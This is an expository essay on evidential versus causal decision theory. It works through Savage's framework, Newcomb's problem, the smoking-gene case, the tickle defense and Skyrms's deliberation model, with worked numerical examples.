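# How decision theories treat an act's influence on the states it is scored by

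## How an act is scored, and why influence on the states matters

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what each option will lead to. Most decision theorists score an act by rating how good each possible outcome would be and averaging the ratings, weighted by how likely the outcomes are. The agent should then choose an act with the highest average. An act may help to cause the facts that decide its outcome, as watering a plant keeps it alive, or it may only be a sign of those facts, as packing an umbrella is a sign of rain. Since 1969 philosophers have argued over whether an act should change the weights when it is only a sign. Evidential decision theorists think it should, and causal decision theorists disagree.

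### The basic score

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) breaks a decision into three parts. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out no relevant aspect. A *consequence*, or outcome, is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An *act* is a function that assigns one outcome to each state.

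In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five, using the saucer means having to wash it, and throwing the egg away wastes it if it was good. Savage puts this in a table with a row for each act and a column for each state, and decision theorists have used such tables ever since.

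The states must form a *partition*, a set of which exactly one member is true. This is harder to guarantee than it sounds. In *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, Machina (2003) imagines that the sixth egg turns out to be hollow. The cook then has neither a six-egg omelet nor five spoiled eggs, so neither column fits. The best anyone can do about such surprises is add a catch-all column with a very ill-defined outcome.

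Two sets of numbers complete the table. The agent's *credence* in a state, P(S), is her degree of belief that it holds, on a scale from 0 to 1 and obeying the axioms of probability. Her *utility* for an outcome, u, is a number for how much she values it. The basic score of an act A is then

score(A) = P(S₁)u(A & S₁) + P(S₂)u(A & S₂) + … + P(Sₙ)u(A & Sₙ)

where A & S₁ stands for doing A when S₁ is the true state. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* has a small case to try it on. Carrying an umbrella has utility 0 in the rain and −1 on a dry day, when it is a nuisance; leaving it at home has utility −10 in the rain and 0 on a dry day. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, taking it scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 and leaving it scores 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. The agent should take the umbrella even though she expects a dry day.

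One act *dominates* another when its outcome is better in every state. An agent who goes by the basic score never chooses a dominated act over the act that dominates it, and it takes one line to see why. Subtract the score of B from the score of A:

score(A) − score(B) = Σ P(Sᵢ)[u(A & Sᵢ) − u(B & Sᵢ)]

If A dominates B, every square bracket is positive. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the whole sum is positive. A large part of the argument's appeal is that nobody has to know the credences to use it. But the subtraction works only because each state has the same weight in both scores.

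### Where dominance goes wrong

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she reasons, studying is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, studying is wasted effort then too. So she should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this argument, and Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives it numbers:

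| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying dominates studying because it is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. If her credence in passing is p, the basic score is 9p − 8 for studying and 7p − 2 for not studying. Not studying therefore scores higher by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4 whatever the value of p.

This is a terrible argument, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Letting the weights vary with the act gives

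- studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

and studying wins. The student went wrong by reading down the columns. She compared a pass after a dull evening with a pass after a pleasant one, when what she would mostly be doing by going out is swapping a dull pass (utility 1) for a pleasant fail (utility −2).

*Decision Theory* works through the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of the same mistake with more at stake. A country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will follow its lead. War has utility −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is; peace has utility 0 if both are armed and 50 if neither is. Disarming is therefore better by 50 whether there is war or peace. But someone who believes in deterrence may put the chance of war at 0.1 with the weapons and 0.8 without them, and then arming scores −10 and disarming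 −30. One can reject those credences, as many opponents of deterrence would, but nobody can refute the deterrence theorist by dominance, because the dispute is about how the weapons affect the chance of war.

### Three kinds of independence

The basic score therefore applies only when the states are independent of the acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses of independence.

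*Logical* independence requires only that all four combinations are possible: the act with the state, the act without it, the state without the act, and neither. The exam case meets this condition, since people do study and fail. So logical independence cannot be enough.

A state S is *probabilistically* independent of an act A if the agent's credence in S would not change on learning that she will do A. In symbols, P(S|A) = P(S), where P(S|A) is her credence in S conditional on A. The exam case does not meet this condition. If the student thinks she is as likely to study as not, her credence in passing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and learning that she will study should raise it to 0.9.

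A state is *causally* independent of an act when doing the act makes no difference to whether the state holds. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst quotes a more precise definition from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. It uses the counterfactual conditional A □→ S, which means "if the agent did A, S would hold". S is causally independent of the choice between A and B if and only if A □→ S and B □→ S are both true or both false. For a student who would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't, one conditional is true and the other false, so passing causally depends on her choice.

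Causal and probabilistic independence usually go together, so it took a while for anyone to worry about the difference, but either can hold without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next, though the tosses do not influence each other. In an example of the reverse, a lamp in another room is as likely to be on as off, and a switch reverses its state. Whether the lamp ends up on depends entirely on whether the agent flips the switch, yet her credence that it will be on is one half whatever she does.

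Savage's theory needs acts and states to be independent because of its form. As Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Savage attaches a single probability to each column, so his theory cannot represent a state as more likely under one act than under another. *Decision Theory* credits Savage with seeing this limitation and therefore requiring independence. Machina defines the condition in terms of influence, saying that the likelihoods of the states "cannot be affected by the individual's choice of act", whereas Jeffrey's theory makes the relevant notion probabilistic. The student's table violates independence under both readings, because studying raises her chance of passing and is also evidence that she will pass.

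### Redescribing the states

When a table's states depend on the act, the agent can still use the basic score if it finds better states. In Machina's example, a homeowner is deciding whether to install a lightning rod. Whether the house burns down depends on the rod, so Machina makes that part of the outcome and takes as states a big lightning strike, a small one, and none. In a big strike the house burns with or without the rod, in a small strike it burns only without it, and if there is no strike it survives either way. The rod has no effect on the weather, so the weights can stay fixed.

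The student can copy this. Passing and failing become parts of her outcomes, and her states describe how the result depends on what she does:

| | Pass either way (0.2) | Pass only if I study (0.7) | Fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The score for studying is now 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the score for not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. Both scores are the same as before, but each column now has the same weight in both rows. The dominance argument also no longer applies, because studying is better by 3 in the middle column.

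Savage had already used this method in his omelet example. If a cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, the outcome of breaking the egg into the bowl is uncertain even given that the egg is rotten. Savage therefore splits the two states into four, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thought it obvious that the method works in general.

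Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, uses this method to define states. Savage starts from the states and defines acts as functions from states to outcomes, whereas Karni starts from the acts and the feasible outcomes and defines a state as a function that assigns an outcome to each act. If each of n acts has m possible outcomes, there are mⁿ states. The student has two acts and two results, so there are four states, and the table above leaves out one of them, "pass only if I don't study". She might give it a small credence x (perhaps studying would leave her too tired to think). To keep her 90% and 20%, she must then give 0.2 − x to "pass either way", 0.7 + x to "pass only if I study" and 0.1 − x to "fail either way". Her two original credences therefore don't fully determine her credences in the redescribed states, but they are enough to score both acts, because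 x cancels out of the scores.

Karni calls states of this kind "lists of counterfactuals", and nobody can observe which one is true. A patient who has surgery at one hospital never finds out how the same operation would have gone at another, and a student who studies and passes learns only that she was not in one of the states where studying leads to failure. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to base decision theory on observable facts. Several causal decision theorists nevertheless put such states at the centre of their rules, and David Lewis called a fuller version of them dependency hypotheses.

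The repair also assumes that her decision to study is not evidence about which column she is in, since it uses the weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 whether or not she studies. That assumption fails if the exam tests a talent which students either have or lack, studying makes no difference to anyone's result, and the talented students are also the conscientious ones. She could still be 90% confident of passing supposing she studies and 20% confident supposing she doesn't. But now only "pass either way" and "fail either way" are possible, and an evening out makes her better off by 4 or by 6. If she lets the act shift the weights as before, she again gets 0.1 for studying against −0.6 for going out, and stays in to study. The two cases have the same utilities and conditional credences, and differ only in what causes what.

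### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous among philosophers when he published it in 1969. The agent faces two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the box with the uncertain contents. A predictor with an excellent record has forecast her choice. If he predicted that she would take only the uncertain box, he put the million in it. If he predicted that she would take both, or that she would let a random event decide, he left it empty. She knows all of this, and she chooses after he has filled the box or left it empty. Most later versions make the $1,000 box transparent. Schmidtz and Wright note that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, but this makes no substantive difference.

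| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There is a good argument for each choice. Nozick, writing in Gardner's *Scientific American* column (*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, 1974), put them roughly as follows. If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it and left the second box empty, so she will almost certainly get $1,000. If she takes one box, he will almost certainly have foreseen that too, and she will almost certainly get a million. On any ordinary view of the value of money she should take one box, and weighting the states by their conditional probabilities supports this by a wide margin.

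The opposing argument, for taking both boxes, is dominance. The $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't. If it is, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way, she is $1,000 better off taking both. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the box and can signal which choice is better for her. Whatever the friend has seen, the signal will be to take both. The agent therefore already knows what a fully informed and well-disposed adviser would tell her, and it is hard to see why she should need a real adviser before acting on that advice.

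Of the first 148 readers of the magazine who wrote in to answer the problem, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Most of the others thought the set-up was impossible or inconsistent.

The states in the table are logically independent of the acts, since the predictor can err. They are also causally independent, because nothing the agent does now can change what the predictor has already predicted. But they are not probabilistically independent, because her taking both boxes would be strong evidence that he predicted it.

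Could she redescribe the states, as the student did? She can, but it does not help. Instead of asking what the predictor forecast, she can ask whether he got it right:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, these states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Neither act dominates, and taking one box scores far better when credence in the left-hand column is high. But the states are not causally independent of the acts. If the predictor has predicted one box, taking one box would make his prediction correct and taking both would make it mistaken. Savage's requirement therefore selects this table if "independent" means probabilistically independent, and the other table if it means causally independent. The basic score favors taking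 one box in this table and taking both in the other. Each side can object that the other, like the student with the exam, is using states that depend on the acts.

Nozick had considered a rule based on probabilities alone, under which an agent follows dominance if and only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise weights the outcomes by the conditional probabilities. He rejected it because of cases like this one, which he retold in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards the scholarly life. T did not have the gene. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a professional baseball player, whether or not he has the disease. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father, so he chooses baseball to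 make an early death less likely. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The identity of the man's father was fixed before the man was born, and his choice of career can change only his estimate of it.

The example is strong evidence that probabilistic dependence is not always a reason to abandon dominance. It is weaker evidence about Newcomb's problem, and Nozick was careful on this point. Someone who takes one box can agree about the baseball player and insist that the predictor is different. Whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than the career choice might also be a reason to decide it differently, so anyone who argues from the parallel needs to explain why one case is clear and the other isn't. Nozick asked the same of readers who had argued for one box by comparing the problem to a game in which the agent openly moves first.

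The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a neutral notation, P(S if A), for the probability of the state S if the agent does the act A. An act's score weights each outcome by this probability, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about how to read the "if". An evidential decision theorist reads it as the conditional probability P(S|A), which gives the evidential score, V(A). A causal decision theorist wants a probability that reflects only what the act would bring about, which gives the causal score, U(A). The two readings agree for the student whose studying really does help her to pass, but they differ for the agent in front of the boxes, who has to know which kind of dependence should determine the weights.

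## Scoring an act by conditional probability

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey worked out the evidential reading of the "if". His rule keeps the basic score but weights each state by the agent's credence in that state conditional on the act.

V(A) = P(S₁|A)u(A & S₁) + P(S₂|A)u(A & S₂) + … + P(Sₙ|A)u(A & Sₙ)

The conditional probability of a state S given an act A, P(S|A), is P(A & S)/P(A), the share of the student's credence in A that also goes to S. She was already using this rule when she let her weights vary with the act.

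### News value

Savage treats acts, states and outcomes as three different kinds of thing. Jeffrey treats all three as *propositions*, which are true or false. Philosophers often picture a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so "I study tonight" is the set of worlds in which the speaker studies tonight. A proposition counts as an act if the agent can choose whether to make it true, but V assigns values to other propositions too. Jeffrey points out in *Decision* that one can prefer sun tomorrow to rain while knowing that one can't affect the weather.

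V is often called *news value*, because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a picnic that may take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose these have utilities of 10, 4 and 0, and the agent learns only that the picnic won't be in Cedar Park. If she thinks Alder nine times as likely as Buckeye, the news is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If she thinks Buckeye nine times as likely as Alder, it is worth 4.6. The weights are her credences on the supposition that the news is true. Unconditional credences would give every unlikely proposition a value near zero, even if its truth would be very good or very bad.

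Jeffrey's rule scores an act in the same way, as a piece of news about the agent herself. V(A) is high if learning that she will do A should make her expect good things, and it doesn't matter why she should expect them. The reason lies in the conditional probabilities. Dividing P(S|A) by P(S) gives

P(S|A)/P(S) = P(A & S)/(P(A)P(S)) = P(A|S)/P(A)

so if the act makes the state more likely by some factor, the state makes the act more likely by the same factor. Jeffrey notes that a correlation of this kind cannot distinguish cause from effect. The act may promote the state, the state may promote the act, or some third thing may promote both, and the numbers can be identical in all three cases. V uses only those numbers and the utilities, so it counts every correlation between act and state.

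### The same score from every partition

In Newcomb's problem the basic score gave opposite answers depending on whether the columns described what the predictor forecast or whether he got it right. V can't do this, and the proof is short. Assume for simplicity that there are finitely many possible worlds, each of which settles everything the agent cares about, and let v(w) be the utility of world w. Schwarz writes the value of a proposition as an average over worlds:

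V(A) = Σ P(w|A)v(w)

No states appear in this formula. Now choose any partition into states. Each world in which the agent does A belongs to exactly one state S, and for that world

P(w|A) = P(S|A) × P(w|A & S)

because P(w)/P(A) is the product of P(A & S)/P(A) and P(w)/P(A & S). Put this into the average and group the worlds by state:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × [the sum of P(w|A & S)v(w) over the worlds in A & S]

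The square bracket is the first formula again, applied to A & S instead of A. So

V(A) = Σ P(S|A)V(A & S)

and this holds for whatever partition one chose. (A state that is certain not to occur together with A has a weight of zero and drops out.) If A & S settles everything the agent cares about, V(A & S) is simply the utility u(A & S), and the result is Jeffrey's rule as stated above. If the states are coarser than that, the number in each cell is itself an average.

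This is why Jeffrey's theory does not require the states to be independent of the acts. The rule gives the basic score when a state is probabilistically independent of an act, and otherwise adjusts the state's weight to account for the dependence. *Decision Theory*, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry by Steele and Stefánsson, describes a smoker deciding whether to quit. Her natural states are the different lengths of time she may live. Savage would have her redescribe them, as the student did with hers, but Jeffrey lets her keep them.

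Steele and Stefánsson also see a deeper problem with Savage's requirement. Savage wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences among acts, but to set up a table that meets his requirement, one must already know which states she believes to be independent of her acts.

An agent can even use outcomes instead of states as her partition. Suppose someone offers her a choice between £10 for sure and a coin toss that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails, and will not toss the coin if she takes the £10. "Heads" and "tails" are then awkward states, because neither will come true if she takes the £10. If she uses outcomes, the toss scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, the same as the sure payment.

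This shows that the rule gives consistent results however the table is drawn, but not that V is the right thing to maximize. Some versions of the causal score have the same advantage.

### What the rule needs instead

Jeffrey's agent needs credences in combinations of acts and states, and therefore in her own acts, whereas Savage's agent needs credences only in the states. If the student thinks she is as likely to study as not, her credences might be 0.45 for studying and passing, 0.05 for studying and failing, 0.10 for going out and passing, and 0.40 for going out and failing. Her conditional credence in passing if she studies is then 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If she gave studying only a 10% chance, the first two numbers might be 0.09 and 0.01, and the ratio would still be 0.9. So an act's probability can change without changing its score, as long as the conditional credences stay the same.

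Some philosophers object to giving acts probabilities at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention Isaac Levi, who argued that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation, and James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who defended them. Jeffrey's approach also has the drawback that its conditions on an agent's preferences, unlike Savage's, don't determine her credences uniquely.

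The act's probability must also be above zero, because otherwise P(S|A) is 0/0. This causes trouble once an agent has made up her mind. Joyce explains in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999) that when she is certain she will do A, V(A) equals the value of "A or not-A", which is true whatever happens, and the value of not-A is undefined. She seems to have become indifferent to her favorite option just by choosing it. Jeffrey replied that one should compare her values before and after she decided. If "A or not-A" is worth more to her afterwards, she sees herself as better off for having chosen A.

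Joyce accepts this, but objects that it doesn't help the agent compare the acts she has ruled out. She may have chosen A because A is better than B and B is better than C. On Jeffrey's approach she can still say that A is better than the others, but she can no longer say that B is better than C. Joyce therefore replaces the ratio with a Rényi–Popper measure, which can give P(S|B) a value even when P(B) is zero. Someone who has irrevocably decided to take both of Newcomb's boxes can then still judge that taking one would have been better news. However, the agent's conditional credences no longer all follow from her unconditional ones, so she needs additional credences.

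### Newcomb's problem by the numbers

Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the predictor has foreseen her choice, whichever choice she makes, and that each dollar is worth the same to her. In the table whose columns are the two predictions, the scores are

- one box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

In the table whose columns are "correct" and "mistaken", the weights are 0.95 and 0.05 in both rows, and the scores are again 950,000 and 51,000.

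How accurate must the predictor be for one box to win? Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls the accuracy R and assumes that it is the same for both choices. One box has the higher score when

1,000,000R > 1,001,000(1 − R) + 1,000R

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, so the inequality becomes 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, which means the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

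Jeffrey states the condition without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. Taking one box scores higher if the probability that the opaque box is empty is more than 0.001 higher given that she takes both boxes than given that she takes one. The 0.001 is the ratio of the two prizes, $1,000 to $1,000,000. If the larger prize were only ten times the smaller, a predictor equally accurate for both choices would still only need an accuracy above 0.55.

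Evidential scores favor taking one box even when the predictor is only modestly accurate, which is a problem for anyone drawn to one box only because the predictor is so good. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the accuracy were 0.6, but the evidential scores would then be 600,000 for one box and 401,000 for two. Neal disagrees with Nozick and thinks many people would still take one box. Whoever is right, a person who switches to both boxes at 0.6 is not maximizing V, unless money has a very unusual utility for her.

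R also has to be the agent's own credence given everything she knows, which can differ from the predictor's track record. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which a predictor called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asked one contestant only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and she was. Her classmates all think that taking one box is silly. Neal points out that she can work out before choosing that her box is almost certainly empty. If she is sure of it, taking one box scores 0 and taking both scores 1,000, so the evidential rule favors taking both. Putting 0.99 into the formula would have been a mistake, because she learns nothing from her choice beyond what she had already learned from Cassandra's question.

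### When smoking is harmless

In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. Tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke, and the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take that hypothesis seriously. The hypothesis was wrong, but an agent who believed it would face a choice much like that of Nozick's baseball player.

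In Jeffrey's version, the correlation comes from the gene, and he writes that smoking is "bad news for smokers but not bad for their health". The smoker has a credence of 0.3 that she carries the bad form of the gene. People with the bad form have a 90% chance of smoking and a 20% chance of cancer; people with the good form have a 50% chance of smoking and a 1% chance of cancer. Among people with the same form, smoking makes no difference to the risk. But continuing to smoke would raise her credence that she has the bad form to 0.27/0.62, or about 0.44, and quitting would lower it to 0.03/0.38, or about 0.08. Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits.

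*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses starker numbers:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't, so the scores are

- smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- not smoking: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

The evidential rule favors giving up. Yet smoking is better by 1 if she gets cancer and better by 1 if she doesn't, and she is sure that her choice has no effect on which it will be. Subtracting one score from the other separates the two things that V adds together:

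V(smoke) − V(don't smoke) = 1 − 10 × [P(cancer|smoke) − P(cancer|don't smoke)] = 1 − 6 = −5

The 1 is the pleasure of smoking, the only thing smoking would cause. The 6 comes entirely from what smoking would reveal about her genes. If smoking did cause cancer and the probabilities were the same, the scores would still be −7 and −2, even though quitting would then protect her. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with 1,000 in place of the 1 and 1,000,000 in place of the 10.

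Her reason for quitting also depends on her not knowing which form of the gene she has. In Jeffrey's version, quitting scores 1.8 higher than continuing while she is unsure. Continuing would score 4.2 higher than quitting if she learned she had the bad form, and 4.96 higher if she learned she had the good form. She can therefore tell in advance that a genetic test would make her want to continue, whatever the result.

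### Good signs and good results

The evidential rule is attractive even to its critics. Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), calls Jeffrey's theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical" before arguing that it is wrong. Anyone with credences and utilities can apply it without first deciding what causes what. This matters to philosophers who think causation is too obscure to build a theory on. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces some of the resistance to causal rules to positivists, who would not rely on causation without a definition in terms of observable phenomena. Causal decision theorists answer that positivism is mistaken and that philosophers should deal with puzzles about causation by clarifying it.

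Another argument for the rule of choosing the act with the highest V is that V(A) measures how desirable A is, all things considered, and it seems obvious that an agent should choose the most desirable act open to her. A causal decision theorist has to say that a rational agent sometimes chooses the less desirable of two acts, which sounds odd. But the argument is weakened by the fact that "desirable" here means whatever Jeffrey's averages measure. Someone who thinks an act's value lies in what it would bring about will reject both the averages and the rule.

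Lewis objects that the rule recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The smoker who follows it gives up something she enjoys in order to have better evidence about her health, when her health will be the same either way. This doesn't mean that she cares more about hearing good news than about staying healthy. Her −10 is for having cancer, and she would assign it even if nobody ever diagnosed the disease.

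A variation on Newcomb's problem illustrates the charge. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays him £100,000. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, because doing so is worth £1,000 more whatever she has seen. If he is still 95% reliable, taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so being shown the contents scores 51,000. Paying him and then taking one box scores 950,000 − 100,000 = 850,000. Under the evidential rule, she should therefore pay a large sum to avoid free information about her own prize. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits this observation to the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

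The rule looks less bad in some other cases. Suppose two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If one confesses, she gets 5 years if her partner also confesses and none if he stays silent. If she stays silent, she gets 8 years if he confesses and 1 year if he doesn't. If she is 80% confident that he will do whatever she does, confessing scores 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4 and silence scores 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.4, so the rule favors silence. Confessing still gets her a shorter sentence whatever he does. But the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating in such cases, which here means staying silent, on the ground that both prisoners will reason their way to the same answer.

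Voting is a more familiar example. Suppose someone values her candidate's victory at 100 and defeat at −100, thinks a single vote has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, and would lose 1 by going to the polls. Her own vote is worth about 200/10,000 = 0.02, far less than the 1 she would lose. But if she thinks that 1% or 2% of her candidate's supporters will reach the same decision for the same reasons, her decision to vote is evidence of a turnout that could swing a close election, and the evidential rule probably favors voting. Anyone who considers this a good reason to vote is relying on a correlation, as the smoker does.

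Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, thinks Lewis's charge is too broad. An act can be a sign that the world is already good in ways the agent can't control, and also a sign that the act itself would do a lot of good. Gallow thinks only the first kind of news is irrelevant to what the agent should do. The smoker's news is of the first kind because it concerns a gene she was born with.

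Jeffrey came to accept that taking both boxes was right and looked for ways to amend his theory, though in *Decision* he doubts whether Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision problem. Other defenders of the evidential rule agree that the smoker has no reason to quit but deny that the rule implies she should. They argue that if the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, she can already feel whether she has that desire, so lighting a cigarette would give her no further evidence about her genes.

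## Self-knowledge and probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers call this reply about the smoker's desire the *tickle defense*. Schwarz explains in his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the name comes from the assumption that the gene causes a noticeable "tickle". If the reply worked in every such case, an agent who knew her own mind would take both of Newcomb's boxes under either rule, and the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists would hardly matter in practice. How far the reply works depends on what an agent can know about her decision while she is still making it. Some philosophers deny that she should even assign a probability to that decision.

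### Screening off

A fact T *screens off* an act A from a state S when the act is no further evidence about the state for someone who knows T:

P(S|A & T) = P(S|T)

Suppose half of all people crave cigarettes. Nine in ten of those with the craving smoke, and so do one in ten of the others. Whether or not they smoke, 87.5% of people with the craving get cancer, and 12.5% of those without it do. The cancer rate is then 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8 among smokers and 0.2 among non-smokers, as in the earlier table. But a woman who knows she has the craving should put her risk at 0.875 whether or not she smokes. Smoking now scores −7.75 under the evidential rule and not smoking scores −8.75, so smoking comes out ahead by 1, the value of the pleasure.

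Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) gives a similar example for Newcomb's problem. If the agent's little finger tickles exactly when the million is in the box, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. Real evidence of this kind would probably be less complete. By Jeffrey's condition, taking both boxes has the higher expected value only if P(M|one box & T) is less than 0.001 higher than P(M|both boxes & T), where M means that the million is in the opaque box. An agent who follows the evidential rule should still take one box even if her self-knowledge has reduced the gap from 0.9 to 0.01.

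### Eells's argument

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute for the tickling finger, namely a proposition about her own beliefs and desires. He called this substitute a *metatickle*.

1. Something in the agent must explain both the prediction and her choice, or the predictor could not forecast what she will do.
2. If she is rational, this common cause can lead her to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act the best one.
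3. By reflecting on the decision, she finds out what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the common cause, and so none about the contents of the box.
5. The million is now equally probable whichever act she supposes, and taking both boxes scores $1,000 more.

Jeffrey defended a version without the common cause. He held that an agent acts on the credences and utilities she has at the end of deliberation, so once she knows those, she knows nearly everything her act could reveal.

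Self-knowledge cannot make the prediction independent of the agent's act if she is certain that the predictor is right. She then gives probability zero to taking one box and finding it empty, and learning a further fact T cannot raise that probability. P(M|one box & T) stays at 1 and P(M|both boxes & T) at 0 for every T that leaves both acts possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued that certainty about the predictor's accuracy does not change the character of the problem and that she should still take both boxes. If he is right, the tickle defense fails in this case. Paul Horwich, another critic Huttegger cites, favors taking one box, and anyone who agrees with him about that has no reason to want the defense to succeed.

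Lewis granted that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem. He objected that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Something besides her beliefs and desires may influence such a person's choices, or she may not know how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is also very demanding, since it requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that one should compare the best version of each theory. That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question about what a partly rational person should do. The evidential rule will often still tell her to take one box, because it does so whenever the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by just over 0.001.

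A further objection to step 2 is that the common cause might affect which decision rule a person follows, as Nozick had already suggested. Eells thought a rational person's choice of rule must be independent of any such cause. Neal answers that this requires everyone involved to have made no mistake about decision theory, but the debate over Newcomb's problem shows that thoughtful people make such mistakes and persist in them for decades.

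Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential rule, rejects the possibility for a different reason. He argues that a gene that promotes smoking must do so even among people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of cancer. Those people would make the same choice under the evidential rule as under the causal one, so the gene must work through desire. Neal agrees about Ahmed's case but describes another, in which everybody knows about the correlation and everybody wants to smoke. Smokers and non-smokers there differ only in the rule they follow. A woman in this population has the same beliefs and desires as everyone else, so she learns nothing about her genes by reflecting on what she believes and wants.

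This seems to be the most serious objection, because Newcomb's problem is usually like Neal's case. Everyone who faces the boxes knows the set-up and wants the money, and the predictor succeeds largely by forecasting how each person will reason. Eells could reply that an agent can also learn which rule she follows. But she may learn this only by reaching a decision, and she needs to know it beforehand.

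### Does deliberation close the gap?

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires. Skyrms modeled this process, and the model gave a result they would not have wanted.

Let p be the agent's credence that she will take both boxes. In Skyrms's model, p rises when two-boxing has the higher evidential score and falls when one-boxing does. He represents her growing self-knowledge by making the gap between P(M|one box) and P(M|both boxes) shrink smoothly to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

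Suppose the gap is 3.6p(1 − p), which is 0.9 when she is undecided (p = 0.5). One box scores higher whenever the gap exceeds 0.001, which happens when p is between about 0.0003 and 0.9997. So unless she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will take both boxes, she drifts towards taking one and stops at p ≈ 0.0003, where the scores are equal. If p falls any lower, taking both boxes scores higher and p rises again. Skyrms wrote that such an agent is almost sure that one box is right, "but never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

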